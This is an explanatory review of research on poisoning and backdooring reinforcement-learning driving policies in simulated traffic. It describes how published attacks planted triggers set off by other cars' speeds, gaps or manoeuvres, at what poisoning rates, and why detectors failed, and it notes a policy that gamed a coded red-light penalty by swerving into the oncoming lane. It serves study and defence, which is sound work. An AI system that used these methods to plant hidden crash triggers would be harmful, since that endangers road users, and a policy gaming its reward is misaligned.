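# Training-time attacks on driving policies learned in simulated traffic

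## How driving policies are trained in simulated traffic, and what an attacker can change

A driving policy is a trained function that maps what an automated vehicle observes to steering, throttle or a manoeuvre such as a lane change. Many developers now train driving policies by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to drive in ways that earn it more reward. This involves many crashes, so the training takes place in simulated traffic.

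An attacker who can alter the recorded data, the other vehicles, the simulator or the updates from another learner can shape what the policy learns without touching the finished car. The training procedure runs as designed but produces a faulty policy. In the most worrying cases, the fault stays hidden until the car meets a traffic situation that the attacker chose in advance.

### A lane merge as a decision process

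Suppose a car on a slip road has to join a motorway in front of a car already in the lane, the follower. RL theory treats this task as a Markov decision process, whose parts Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) explain with driving examples in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*. The state describes both cars' positions and speeds, and how much slip road remains, at one moment. The action is what the merging car does next (accelerate, brake, hold, steer across). A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. After every action, the car receives a reward, a single number that might be +1 for getting into the lane, −10 for a collision and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the present state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next. A state containing only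 the cars' positions would not meet this condition, because it would not show whether the follower is closing in.

The learner tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward five seconds away is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

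If the follower yields with probability p, merging now is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10). Waiting five seconds for a gap that is certain to be safe is worth 0.61, so merging now is better only if p exceeds about 0.96. With the same car and the same reward, a policy will therefore learn to merge immediately if followers yield 99 times in 100 during training, but to wait if they yield 90 times in 100.

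The learner is not given p, so it has to estimate expected returns from experience. A value function estimates the expected return from a state, and a Q-function estimates the expected return from taking a particular action in that state. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the state's value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in recent driving work, repeatedly updates the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

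When the follower also pursues its own aims, the decision process becomes a Markov game. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) models driving this way for 32 vehicles. The vehicles share one state, but each observes only part of it, chooses its own action from 91 combinations of acceleration and steering, and has its own reward function. The next state depends on all 32 actions, so the merging car's reward for steering across depends on what the follower does at the same moment.

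If the follower's policy stays fixed, the game collapses back into a decision process for the merging car. Write π_F(b | s) for the probability that the follower takes action b in state s. The merging car then faces the transition function

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_F(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

and the follower's habits have become part of the world. Whoever writes those habits writes part of what the merging car learns from. If the follower is learning too, π_F shifts as training goes on and the merging car is aiming at a moving target.

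A simulated road can have many vehicles but only one learner. Demontis and colleagues call a problem multi-agent whenever several agents influence the environment, which covers almost any road, but multi-agent learning requires several vehicles to be learning at once. In a number of the published attacks on driving policies, only one vehicle on a busy road is learning, and the rest follow rules or recordings. Such an experiment can show that an attack can reach a learner through the surrounding traffic, but not how a fault spreads from one learner to another.

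### Logs, supplied traffic and self-play

Offline RL does not use a simulator during learning. The learner receives a fixed set of recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states, actions, rewards and next states, and has to find a good policy without any further driving. Demontis and colleagues found that it was the least used kind of RL in 2021 because it lacked evaluation benchmarks, but they thought it promising because large datasets already exist. Offline RL has a security weakness because the learner cannot drive again to check whether a recorded reward is false. If the log contains a hundred merges in which cutting off the following vehicle earned +1, the learner will treat that as a good way to merge.

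The alternative is to let the policy drive in a simulator among other simulated cars. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani et al., 2024) describes the usual kinds. Rule-based cars keep their distance using a formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model. Replayed cars repeat what a human driver once did. Learned cars run a policy trained earlier. Replayed cars look the most realistic but react the least, so one will drive straight into a car that wasn't there when the recording was made. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replay to walking into a video, because the traffic doesn't respond to anything the car does. Some simulators partly fix this by letting replayed cars brake when something pulls in front of them.

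Learned traffic reacts properly, but developers often get it from outside sources. Kazemkhani and colleagues published a set of ready-made driving agents with their simulator, and warn that these are extremely aggressive about reaching their goals. *SPACeR* (Chang and Rangesh, 2026) describes human-like traffic agents that Applied Intuition builds into its simulation products. A developer who loads such agents is trusting whoever supplied π_F.

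In self-play, every car on the motorway runs some version of the policy being trained. The merging car and the follower improve together, so the traffic gets harder as the learner gets better, and nobody has to script a merge. But the copies can settle on conventions that no human shares. *SPACeR* (2025), the research paper behind those commercial agents, names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

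Researchers in this field often use the same few simulators. SUMO is an open-source program that simulates large numbers of vehicles on a road network using car-following rules, and Flow is a software layer that lets an RL algorithm control some of those vehicles. Highway-env is a small, fast set of driving tasks (a motorway, a merge, a roundabout) with simple rule-based traffic. MetaDrive builds road layouts from blocks, can also load recorded traffic, and supports several learning vehicles at once. CARLA provides background traffic with adjustable behaviour and renders towns in enough detail to simulate cameras and lidar, but this detail makes it slow for large-scale RL.

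GPUDrive leaves out the visual detail and runs over a million simulation steps a second on a graphics processor. It rebuilds scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of more than 100,000 recorded traffic scenarios. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *PufferDrive 2.0* that training on 10,000 Waymo scenarios took about 24 hours with GPUDrive and takes about 15 minutes with its successor, PufferDrive, on a single processor. Faster training helps researchers, but it also lets an attacker rehearse with little computing time.

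### How far self-play has gone

The best-known demonstration of scale is Gigaflow, a simulator that a team at Apple presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained one policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated world held up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one network of six million parameters. To vary their behaviour, the team gave each road user its own random weights on the parts of the reward. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a rare few would drive against the traffic. No road user could see another's weights or destination.

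In a test where a blockage forced several motorway lanes into one, the policy could not merge across multiple lanes after a billion steps of experience. It first managed this at around five billion steps and became reliable only at a hundred billion. The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three outside benchmarks without having trained on any of them.

In a long test inside Gigaflow, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. The paper cites a rate of about one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. The two figures are hard to compare because, for the long test, the team reduced the random disturbances, let the policy act more often, and set every driver on the road, all copies of the same policy, to put safety first.

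*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed the Gigaflow recipe in PufferDrive, on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Its policies scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, against 93 for Gigaflow. The gap is no great surprise, because the models were a tenth of the size and trained on between 57 and 630 years of driving. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected, the policy swung into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line, because the penalty applied only to the line across its own lane. The policy learned this illegal manoeuvre without an attacker, from a small difference between the intended rule and the coded one.

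Company accounts from 2026 put simulated RL near the centre of development work. Pony.ai, which runs robotaxis in China, trains its driver by RL inside a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop and so can stand in for a simulator. *The Evolution of Pony.ai’s World Model* describes the system as running in production, and warns that an inaccurate world model can teach the wrong behaviour and leave the policy worse than plain imitation of human drivers. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training the company's lorries on merges and cut-ins that self-play agents generate, for instance by ordering 60% of the simulated drivers to change lane at once. PlusAI combines this with data from more than 7 million miles of expert driving and a separate safety layer that screens every planned path. Waymo calls large-scale reactive simulation critical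 and credits it with making RL usable, but says nothing replaces miles driven with no human in the car. All three companies are describing their own products, and in these accounts none gives the share of a deployed policy's training that came from simulation. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) adds that not all experts believe AI-generated training data mirrors reality.

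### Poisoning, backdoors and threat models

Poisoning means altering a policy's training experience to change what it learns. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a set of lectures from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), gives a general scheme. In each round of training, the learner perceives a state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a next state. An attacker may be able to change what the learner perceives, the action that reaches the environment, or the reward and next state it returns. The attacker wants the learner to end up with a chosen target policy instead of the best one.

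An attacker with full control over rewards can make any target policy optimal. The lectures prove that every set of optimal Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function, so any policy is optimal under some reward, and a competent learner trained on that reward will find the policy without further interference. If the size of the reward is limited, the attacker can no longer achieve some targets. The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the environment, which is a strong assumption for traffic.

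A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. Under MPI-SWS's definition, the poisoned policy acts the same as a good policy in every state the good policy normally visits, but in the trigger states it does something with a very low return, such as accelerating hard into the car ahead. For the merging car, the trigger might be a particular sequence of speed changes by the vehicle in front, and the planted response might be to pull across regardless of the follower. Ordinary testing struggles to detect a backdoor because it samples normal traffic, where the two policies act the same.

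Researchers normally describe a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of trigger appearances after which the policy does what the attacker wanted, and its clean performance, which is how well the policy drives when no trigger is present. The poisoning rate is the share of training experience that the attacker alters, and it needs a unit because its value depends on what is counted. If an attacker changes five steps in each of 1% of the recorded drives, and a drive lasts 200 steps, the rate is 1% counted by drives and 0.025% counted by steps, and counting altered vehicles would give another figure.

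These numbers mean little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For example, the attacker in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) knows the victims' algorithms and the global state, can disturb the observations of a limited number of agents by a limited amount, and wants to cause safety violations while the task reward stays close to normal.

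A test-time attack happens after training is over. It leaves the policy unchanged and feeds it bad inputs, such as disturbed sensor readings or manoeuvres that a hostile driver has learned will cause it to make mistakes. These attacks exploit flaws that training left by accident, whereas a training-time attack puts the flaw there deliberately. Backdoors partly overlap with test-time attacks because somebody still has to produce the trigger on the road, but the trigger can be a movement that would be harmless to a policy trained without tampering.

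### Why traffic adds exposure

A driving policy gets much of its observations and reward from other vehicles, whereas an RL system playing a video game alone gets them from the screen and the score. The merging car observes the follower's speed, and whether its reward is +1 or −10 depends partly on whether the follower brakes. The same movement by another vehicle can therefore both teach the policy how to respond and trigger the backdoor, so an attacker doesn't have to edit an image or change the reward code. MPI-SWS already lists unusual actions by other agents as a way to trigger a backdoor, alongside the more familiar sticker in the scene.

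Experiments without an attacker show how strongly other drivers affect a policy's training. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated driver a random collision penalty, drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. Drivers with penalties below a tenth of the maximum were involved in 49% of collisions late in training, although just under a fifth of all pairs of vehicles would include such a driver. The other driver's caution made little difference. Being careful therefore does little to protect a policy from a careless driver's mistakes, and the resulting collisions count against it in training.

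Marvi and colleagues changed other drivers' rewards to improve a driving policy. In each episode, half the vehicles earned extra reward for making their neighbours' policy less certain, while the other half only tried to drive well. The resulting policy transferred better to unfamiliar data than one trained with ordinary self-play. It reached its goal without a collision in 99.12% of cases on the nuPlan benchmark, compared with 97.97% for self-play, and in 82.39% on Argoverse 2, compared with 78.03%. On the Waymo data, its collision rate was slightly higher, at 2.25% compared with 1.92%. The network design also differed a little from the baseline's, so the changed rewards may not account for all of the improvement. Still, if a developer can improve a policy by adjusting how its neighbours behave, an attacker could use the same method to make it worse.

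Sharing a network among vehicles further increases the risk. Gigaflow trains the same six million parameters on the experience of every road user, so one corrupted vehicle can affect how all of them behave. It also discards up to 80% of its training samples, those in which the action turned out about as well as expected, and learns from the rest. This kind of filter keeps rare events with unexpected rewards. A natural guess is that it would keep poisoned samples too, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues study performance, not attacks.

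An attacker can enter at five points, which differ in what the attacker supplies or controls.

1. The whole training job. The attacker trains the policy, choosing rewards, traffic and data at will, and hands over a finished controller. The customer sees only how it drives.
2. The logs. Someone else trains the policy by offline RL, on recordings that the attacker has altered. A few merges now carry false actions or rewards.
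3. The other drivers. The developer keeps control of the learner, its reward and the simulator, but loads the traffic from an outside source. The follower yields, or fails to, according to a pattern the attacker designed.
4. The simulator. Here the attacker changes how the simulated world responds or what it reports back to the learner, so that the same steering command leads somewhere else, or a near miss pays like a clean merge.
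5. A fellow learner. Several vehicles learn together and pool experience or updates, and one of them belongs to the attacker. This is the only entry point that requires more than one learner.

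## When the attacker trains the controller: the first traffic experiments, 2020 to 2022

The idea that a nearby car's movements could set off a planted fault in a driving policy dates from 2020. Earlier backdoors in reinforcement learning mostly relied on a patch of pixels added to a video game's screen, which is little use against a policy that reads speeds and distances. Three papers from 2020 to 2022, two using simulated traffic and one using competitive games, replaced the patch with the behaviour of another agent. In all three, the attacker runs the whole training job and hands over a finished policy.

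### Speeds and gaps as triggers

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) attacked a controller that smooths out traffic jams. When drivers try to circle a track at the same steady speed, small differences in their speeds grow into waves of braking and accelerating, even without an accident or a bottleneck. Field experiments had shown that one automated car can damp these waves, and the Flow software made it possible to train a controller to do this with RL.

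The team simulated a single-lane ring road in SUMO, 230 metres round, with 20 rule-based cars and one RL-controlled car. A second layout had two lanes with 21 vehicles in each. On the single lane, the controller observes the position and speed of its own car and of the car in front. On two lanes, it also observes the cars directly ahead and behind in both. Its reward at each step is

r = [1 − D/v_des]⁺ + [1 − C/c_max]⁺

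where D is the root-mean-square gap between the vehicles' speeds and the desired speed v_des, C is the root-mean-square change in their speeds since the last step, c_max is the largest possible change, and the ⁺ sets negative values to zero. Both averages run over every vehicle on the ring, so the controller earns its reward by calming everyone else. In the single-lane test, it removed the waves in about 50 seconds and left the cars roughly 5 metres apart at 3.8 m/s, or about 14 km/h.

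To plant the backdoor, the team assembled 80,000 observations, each paired with the clean controller's action. They added 800 trigger observations labelled with a harmful acceleration and retrained the network on the mixture, so about 1% of the samples were poisoned. This step doesn't use the reward, because the network learns to copy the labels.

The trigger is a small range of values for the automated car's speed, the speed of the car in front, and the gap between them. An attacker driving the car in front can bring all three into range by slowing down. In one run, the automated car was travelling at 3.99 m/s, 2.17 metres behind the attacker, who was travelling at 2.23 m/s. The clean controller braked at 2.98 m/s² in the same test, which is enough to stop the gap from closing after it has shrunk by about half a metre. The backdoored controller accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and hit the attacker's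 car a second later. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues call this an insurance attack, because many countries hold the driver behind responsible for such a crash.

When this trigger occurs, the two cars are already about 1.2 seconds from colliding, so the backdoor only has to stop the controller from braking. In the two-lane test, the car crashed even though it accelerated at only 0.09 m/s² instead of the planned 0.69 m/s².

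The other aim was to bring the jam back, and the trigger for this was much gentler. The attacker slowed to 3.64 m/s while the automated car was 13.45 metres behind at 3.99 m/s. The backdoored controller braked at 2.1 m/s², where the clean one would have sped up slightly, then accelerated again five seconds later when it met a second trigger state. Human drivers react late and brake harder to compensate, so a disturbance like this grows as it travels back through the traffic. About 25 seconds after the first trigger, the waves had returned and some cars had stopped.

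The crash attack succeeded in all 20 randomly started single-lane simulations. The evidence for the congestion attack and the two-lane crash is weaker because it comes from individual runs. With no trigger present, the backdoored controller collected an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one. To test whether overfitting had made the network vulnerable, the team retrained it with a penalty on large weights, but the backdoor still worked.

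They chose triggers that would look ordinary in the data. They checked this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average after allowing for the data's natural spread and correlations. The crash trigger scored 8.8 and the congestion trigger 15.48, both below the cut-off of 26.98 for 99% of genuine observations. The crash trigger, a near miss, was the more ordinary, probably because gaps on this ring are usually short.

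Two detection methods borrowed from image classification failed. The spectral signature method looks for poisoned samples that stand out along the direction in which the network's internal representations vary most, but here the poisoned samples lay within the spread of the genuine ones. Activation clustering splits the activity of the network's last hidden layer into two groups to try to isolate the poison. The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the data divides, was 0.75 with poisoned data and 0.74 with genuine data. Both methods also need the poisoned samples, which a customer who receives only the finished controller wouldn't have.

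The trigger involves only three numbers, so a cruder check might have worked better: a customer could try every plausible combination and look for absurd accelerations. Speeds up to 5 m/s and gaps up to 15 metres, both in steps of 0.1, give 375,000 cases, which a network this small could process very quickly. *Optimal Smoothing Distribution Exploration for Backdoor Neutralization in Deep Learning-based Traffic Systems* (2023) addressed how to neutralise the backdoor on the same ring road.

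Wang, Sarkar and colleagues also argue that the number of trigger samples an attacker needs doesn't grow with the complexity of the traffic. Five quantities define the trigger region, including drivers' reaction times and the distance at which a follower must brake hard. Each has natural limits, so a fixed number of samples can describe the region to a given accuracy, however much data the clean controller needs. If that is right, the poisoning rate could shrink as training sets grow. But the proof covers only how well the samples describe the trigger region, not whether a larger network trained on far more clean data would still learn the backdoor from 800 examples.

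### An opponent's action as the trigger

On the ring road, the attacker's driving matters only because it sets certain values in the controller's input at one instant. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) asked whether an opponent's action could itself be the trigger for harmful behaviour by the victim that continues after the action ends. They pointed out that an attacker can drive a car into another car's camera view but can't make a landmark disappear.

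Their experiments used a physics simulator with no traffic, in which pairs of simulated bodies, either four-legged "ants" or two-legged humanoids, competed against each other. In Run to Goal they raced to opposite finish lines, in You Shall Not Pass one tried to block the other, and in Sumo they tried to knock each other over.

The attacker first trains one policy to win and another to lose as fast as possible. The losing policy maximises

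Σₜ γᵗ (c − Rₜ)

where Rₜ is the ordinary game reward and c is a negative constant. Subtracting Rₜ makes losing attractive, and c makes every extra step costly. The attacker then writes a program that plays the winning policy until the opponent shows the trigger, and the losing policy afterwards. A customer could find that switch by reading the code, so the attacker records games played by the program and trains a single neural network to imitate them. The switch is then buried in the network's weights.

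The trigger was usually the opponent standing still for a short time. Once the opponent moves again, the victim's current observation may not show that it ever stopped, so the victim used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. This memory fades over a few hundred steps, so the losing policy has to lose quickly. It lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing.

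The trigger cut the victim's winning rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the ant race the rate fell from 49.9% to 23.8%, and in the humanoid race from 47.1% to 9.9%. The victim lost between half and four-fifths of its original wins. In the humanoid race its losses also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because 69.3% of games now ended in a tie. A driving policy that failed in this way might get stuck on the slip road instead of crashing.

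The backdoor was also less well hidden than the one in *Stop-and-Go*. In Sumo, the backdoored policy won 28.1% of games without the trigger, compared with 35.5% for a clean policy. The attack also needed a high poisoning rate. In the ant race, the policy still won 44.2% of games with the trigger when the poisoning rate was 10%, and 26.0% when it was 40%.

Retraining on ordinary games removed only part of the backdoor. After 200 passes over data from 1,000 normal games, the winning rate against an opponent that used the trigger rose by 7 to 15 points in three of the four environments and fell by 5 points in the fourth. Another 500 passes made almost no difference. Wang, Javed and colleagues suggest that the trigger rarely appears in normal play, so retraining on it does little to remove the network's response to the trigger. A later detector, *PolicyCleanse* (2022), focuses on this attack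 and its variants.

### A sequence of driving as the trigger

In *Don't Watch Me*, Yu and Liu (2022) combined the traffic setting with triggers that unfold over time. Their policy had three tasks in a modified version of highway-env: driving on a four-lane motorway among 40 other cars, overtaking on a two-way road, and getting through a two-lane roundabout. The policy observed its own motion and that of up to six cars ahead, then chose to speed up, slow down, cruise, or turn left or right.

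In one motorway trigger, a car ahead in the right-hand lane pulls into the automated car's lane while accelerating, cruises briefly, then moves back and slows down. The backdoor activates only if these manoeuvres happen in that order and the car starts at a certain distance from the automated car. Other simulated cars sometimes drove in a similar way by chance, but they started from the wrong position and did not activate the backdoor.

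The attacker plants the backdoor by changing the reward. Normally, the policy loses reward for a collision and gains it for keeping its distance. For a limited time after each trigger, the attacker's training code rewards it for crashing and for closing in on the car ahead. The policy learns to crash through RL, and a crash with any car earns the reward. In the overtaking task, the attacker's car was two cars ahead of the victim, which hit the innocent car between them, so an investigator would have little reason to suspect the attacker.

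A policy needs memory to learn such a trigger. At the last moment of the motorway sequence, the attacker's car is in the right-hand lane at about 20 m/s, and plenty of innocent cars look the same. A policy without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it has to treat both cases alike. Suppose that 2 in every 100 such observations follow a trigger, and that the crashing action is worth +1 in those cases and −1 in the others. The policy learns the average, −0.96, and drives normally. A recurrent network also keeps a hidden state,

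hₜ = f(oₜ, hₜ₋₁)

which combines the current observation oₜ with a summary of what came before. The same observation now arrives with a different history, and the network can learn +1 for one and −1 for the other.

Yu and Liu tested this by planting the same backdoors in three kinds of network. One had a recurrent layer for memory, another had an attention layer that learns how much weight to give each nearby car, and their own design had both. The table gives the attack success rate, which here means the share of triggers followed by a crash within the attack period.

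| Task | Attention only | Memory only | Memory and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, trigger described above | 4% | 39% | 100% |
| Motorway, another trigger | 5% | 33% | 100% |
| Two-way overtaking | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 31% | 79% | 98.5% |

Without a backdoor, the network with both layers also had the highest average reward in all three tasks. The same architecture helped it follow traffic over time and recognise the trigger.

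In the roundabout, the attack on the attention-only network was counted as successful 31% of the time, even though that network can't remember a sequence. The network also crashed in 36% of roundabout runs with no trigger. The two figures cover different lengths of time, so they can't simply be subtracted, but some of the successes were probably ordinary bad driving. Running a clean policy against the same trigger would show how many.

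Yu and Liu measure clean performance with a "performance variance rate", the difference in average reward between the backdoored and clean policies divided by the clean policy's reward. For the network with both layers, the worst value was 3.1%, on the roundabout. But the collision rate there rose by a fifth, from 20% to 24%. Rewards varied so much between runs that this increase may be due to chance. Even so, an average reward can hide a change that matters for safety.

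Spectral signatures and activation clustering failed again. In image classification, each poisoned image has one wrong label, so a detector may be able to find odd individual samples. Here the trigger and the response are both spread over many steps, and no single step needs to look strange. Trying every combination of inputs might have worked on the ring road, but it is infeasible when the policy reads 49 numbers at each step and the trigger lasts four or five steps.

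In these experiments, the simulator itself took over a suitable car and drove the trigger sequence. One step of the motorway trigger required a speed within 0.5 m/s of the target. A human attacker would have to drive that precisely, and the victim's sensors would have to measure the speed accurately enough, but the experiments tested neither. Later work developed the idea. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Backdoor Attack Against Behavior-Oriented Decision Makers in Metaverse*, reported a success rate above 98% with a performance variance below 1%. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, built triggers from the paths of several vehicles.

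### Does an attacker with this much access need a backdoor?

The main objection to all three experiments is that they give the attacker too much access from the start. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fox in the Henhouse* that read and write access to the victim's training "would obviate the need to attack". They accept that BackdooRL's attacker only needs to act in the environment once the policy is in use. But planting the backdoor still requires full control of training.

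One version of the objection, that someone with this much control could do harm more simply, is weaker if the control ends after training. A contractor who trains a policy and hands it over has no further access to the car. If the policy drives badly, the customer will notice in testing and reject it. A backdoored policy passes the test, and the contractor can still cause a crash months later by driving in front of the car. The objection is much stronger against an insider who can still send software updates to the fleet, since that person could install a bad policy at any time and would use a backdoor only to make the attack harder to detect.

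Another objection is that no sensible developer would give an outsider this much control over training. Yu and Liu reply that companies may outsource training because they lack computing power or suitable simulators. Wang, Javed and colleagues add that a customer may download a ready-made policy. The outsourcing argument has weakened since 2022, because a single machine was enough to train Gigaflow's policy, and companies such as Pony.ai and PlusAI say they train their own. A serious developer of automated vehicles has little reason to buy a complete policy from another company.

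Downloading a compromised model is more plausible. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. 48.1% said they fine-tune models from third parties, and 24.3% said they use no third-party models. 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data. An attacker could therefore reach many companies more easily through a downloaded model than through their training data. If BackdooRL's results carry over to driving, fine-tuning the model wouldn't reliably remove the backdoor.

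But the survey covers AI of every kind, and only 9.2% of respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers. It doesn't show how many of them, if any, start from a downloaded driving policy. The reply therefore applies best to research groups, small companies and anyone building on published driving agents, and rather poorly to the large robotaxi firms. Those firms may still use outside recordings or simulated drivers, and Liu and colleagues later planted a backdoor using only another agent's legitimate actions.

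## Poisoned driving logs: triggers made of several cars in MetaDrive

A company that trains its own driving policies may still buy or download the recordings it trains on. Chen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) studied an attacker who can tamper only with those recordings. They poisoned the data used to train a driving policy by offline RL. The trained policy swerved left or braked hard when two other cars carried out a certain manoeuvre around it.

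Two earlier attacks supplied parts of the method. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) used the paths of cars to poison models that predict where other road users will go. A wrong prediction is dangerous only if the car's planner acts on it, whereas Chen and colleagues poisoned the policy that steers the car. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) planted backdoors in offline RL datasets by adding a fixed trigger to some recorded observations, swapping in bad actions and raising the rewards. Gong and colleagues altered 10% of the data in four tasks, and fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoors. Chen and colleagues kept the false actions and rewards but replaced the fixed trigger with moving traffic.

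### What a data supplier can change

The attacker has access to the whole dataset and can add trajectories and falsify actions and rewards, but doesn't know which algorithm the developer will use and can't control training. Once the policy is on the road, the attacker needs drivers to perform the trigger, preferably without crashing or driving in an obviously aggressive way.

Chen and colleagues compare this attacker to an outside annotation company. Scale AI labelled data for the public driving datasets nuScenes and PandaSet, and the makers of a third, BDD100K, used Amazon's Mechanical Turk. So outsiders routinely handle driving data, but the attack needs more access than a labelling job usually gives. Annotators mostly mark what is in a scene, for example by drawing boxes around cars. The steering and throttle values come from the car's own records, and developers can recalculate the reward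 with their own formula, which would overwrite a false one. The poisoned drives are also new drives with extra cars in them, so relabelling old drives could not produce them.

A better fit is an attacker who publishes a complete dataset with the actions and rewards already filled in. In *BAFFLE*, hostile users download an open-source RL dataset, modify it and share it again.

Chen and colleagues also say that their attacker knows nothing about the victim's decision process. But the attacker must know a fair amount about the task, because the attack involves recording new drives in the same simulator, in the format that the victim's policy reads, and setting the false reward relative to the highest genuine one.

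### Writing a manoeuvre as a formula

"Two cars overtake together" is too vague for a computer to check, and plotting every position by hand for several cars would take a long time. The team therefore used temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. Signal temporal logic, the version that suits this job, applies to continuously changing quantities, such as a car's position, and allows exact time limits (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*).

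Chen and colleagues define three conditions on a car, a region of road and a time window:

- Reach: the car is inside the region at some moment in the window.
- Avoid: the car is outside the region throughout the window.
- Stay: the car is inside the region throughout the window.

These can be combined into longer formulas with "and", "or" and "not". The formula for two cars passing the victim on both sides requires the left car to reach a region ahead of the victim on the left, and the right car to reach one ahead on the right, each within its own time window. How closely the two cars must be synchronised depends on the length of the windows.

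A trajectory also gets a score for how well it fits the formula. Let d(t) be the distance from the car to the edge of the region at time t, counted as positive inside the region and negative outside. The scores are then

reach = max d(t), stay = min d(t), avoid = min (−d(t))

over the time window. A reach condition depends on the car's best moment, and a stay condition on its worst. When "and" joins several conditions, the lowest score counts. A positive total means that the trajectory satisfies the formula.

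In the experiments, each target region was a square with sides of length 1. Suppose the units are metres, and the left car gets 0.4 metres inside its square while the right car never comes closer than 6 metres to its own. The two conditions score 0.4 and −6, and the manoeuvre as a whole gets the lower score, −6, however well the left car does.

To produce the trigger drives, the team controlled the attacking cars with simple rule-based drivers that could follow a lane, overtake or brake suddenly. A program ran the simulation, scored the result and changed the starting positions and speeds at random until the score was positive. The resulting paths obey the simulator's physics because simulated cars drove them. Safety testers use similar searches. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that used temporal logic to find traffic in which an automated car breaks its safety rules.

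### Why the attacker needs near misses

Each poisoned drive records a state containing the trigger, the action the attacker wants, and a reward equal to half the maximum final reward. MetaDrive normally rewards a car for forward progress and deducts 5 for hitting another vehicle or 10 for leaving the road. An accurate record of swerving off the road would therefore include a penalty, but an offline learner can't try the swerve to check the recorded reward.

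Poisoned drives alone produce a backdoor that fires far too often. The policy's input consists mainly of distances to nearby vehicles, measured in a ring around the car, so one passing car changes many of the same readings as two. If every recorded drive with a car in that position includes a swerve, nothing in the data trains the policy to swerve only when the second car is also there. In traffic that resembled the trigger without matching it, policies trained this way failed to complete 78% to 100% of their drives, which a developer would notice almost immediately.

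The attacker therefore adds what Chen and colleagues call patch trajectories, in which the traffic does not match the trigger and the victim drives correctly. They used equal numbers of patch trajectories and poisoned drives. The failure rate in traffic similar to the trigger then fell to between 0% and 13%, and the real trigger worked as well as before.

This test was rather easy to pass. It recreated the traffic from the patch trajectories, so it shows that the policy learned those exceptions but not that it would ignore other similar traffic. The near misses also weren't very close, because a drive qualified only if it scored below −15, which is about three car lengths if the score is in metres. Drives scoring between −15 and 0 were left out, so the policy may well swerve in some of them. The published algorithm also requires every attacking car to score below −15, which excludes drives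 where one car passes correctly and the other fails, although this is the false alarm that the team set out to prevent.

Moving the limit closer to the trigger makes the attack less effective. With a limit of −10, the failure rate for the two-car pass fell from 100% to 91% on the easy map. According to the team, this happens because the policy now has to learn opposite responses to very similar traffic.

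The team could not make the trigger depend on speed. They wanted the backdoor to fire only when two cars passed at 60 mph, but it fired at anything from 25 to 80 mph, and near misses at other speeds did not help. This is probably because the policy's input gives the distances to other vehicles but not their speeds, and the team describes no memory in the main learners. The policy may be responding to where the two cars are at one instant, rather than to the overtaking manoeuvre that puts them there. One could test this by placing two cars in the final positions, without the manoeuvre, and seeing whether the policy swerves.

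*UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses examples with correct behaviour, in this case to hide a backdoor until the attacker has them deleted. The attacker contributes poisoned drives and a second batch with the same trigger, good actions and equally high rewards. The second batch counteracts the first during training, so the trigger has little effect when the developer tests the policy. The attacker then asks the data provider to delete the second batch, as privacy rules may allow. When the provider removes that batch's influence from the policy, the backdoor returns. The attack fails if the provider can only delete all of a contributor's data at once. The backdoor also didn't always stay hidden. In one simulated-robot task, the trigger cut performance by 26% before the deletion.

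### Results on three maps

Chen and colleagues trained a single car to reach a destination among rule-driven vehicles on an easy, medium or hard map. The harder maps included crossroads and roundabouts. In some of the tests in *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), 20 to 40 cars learned at once.

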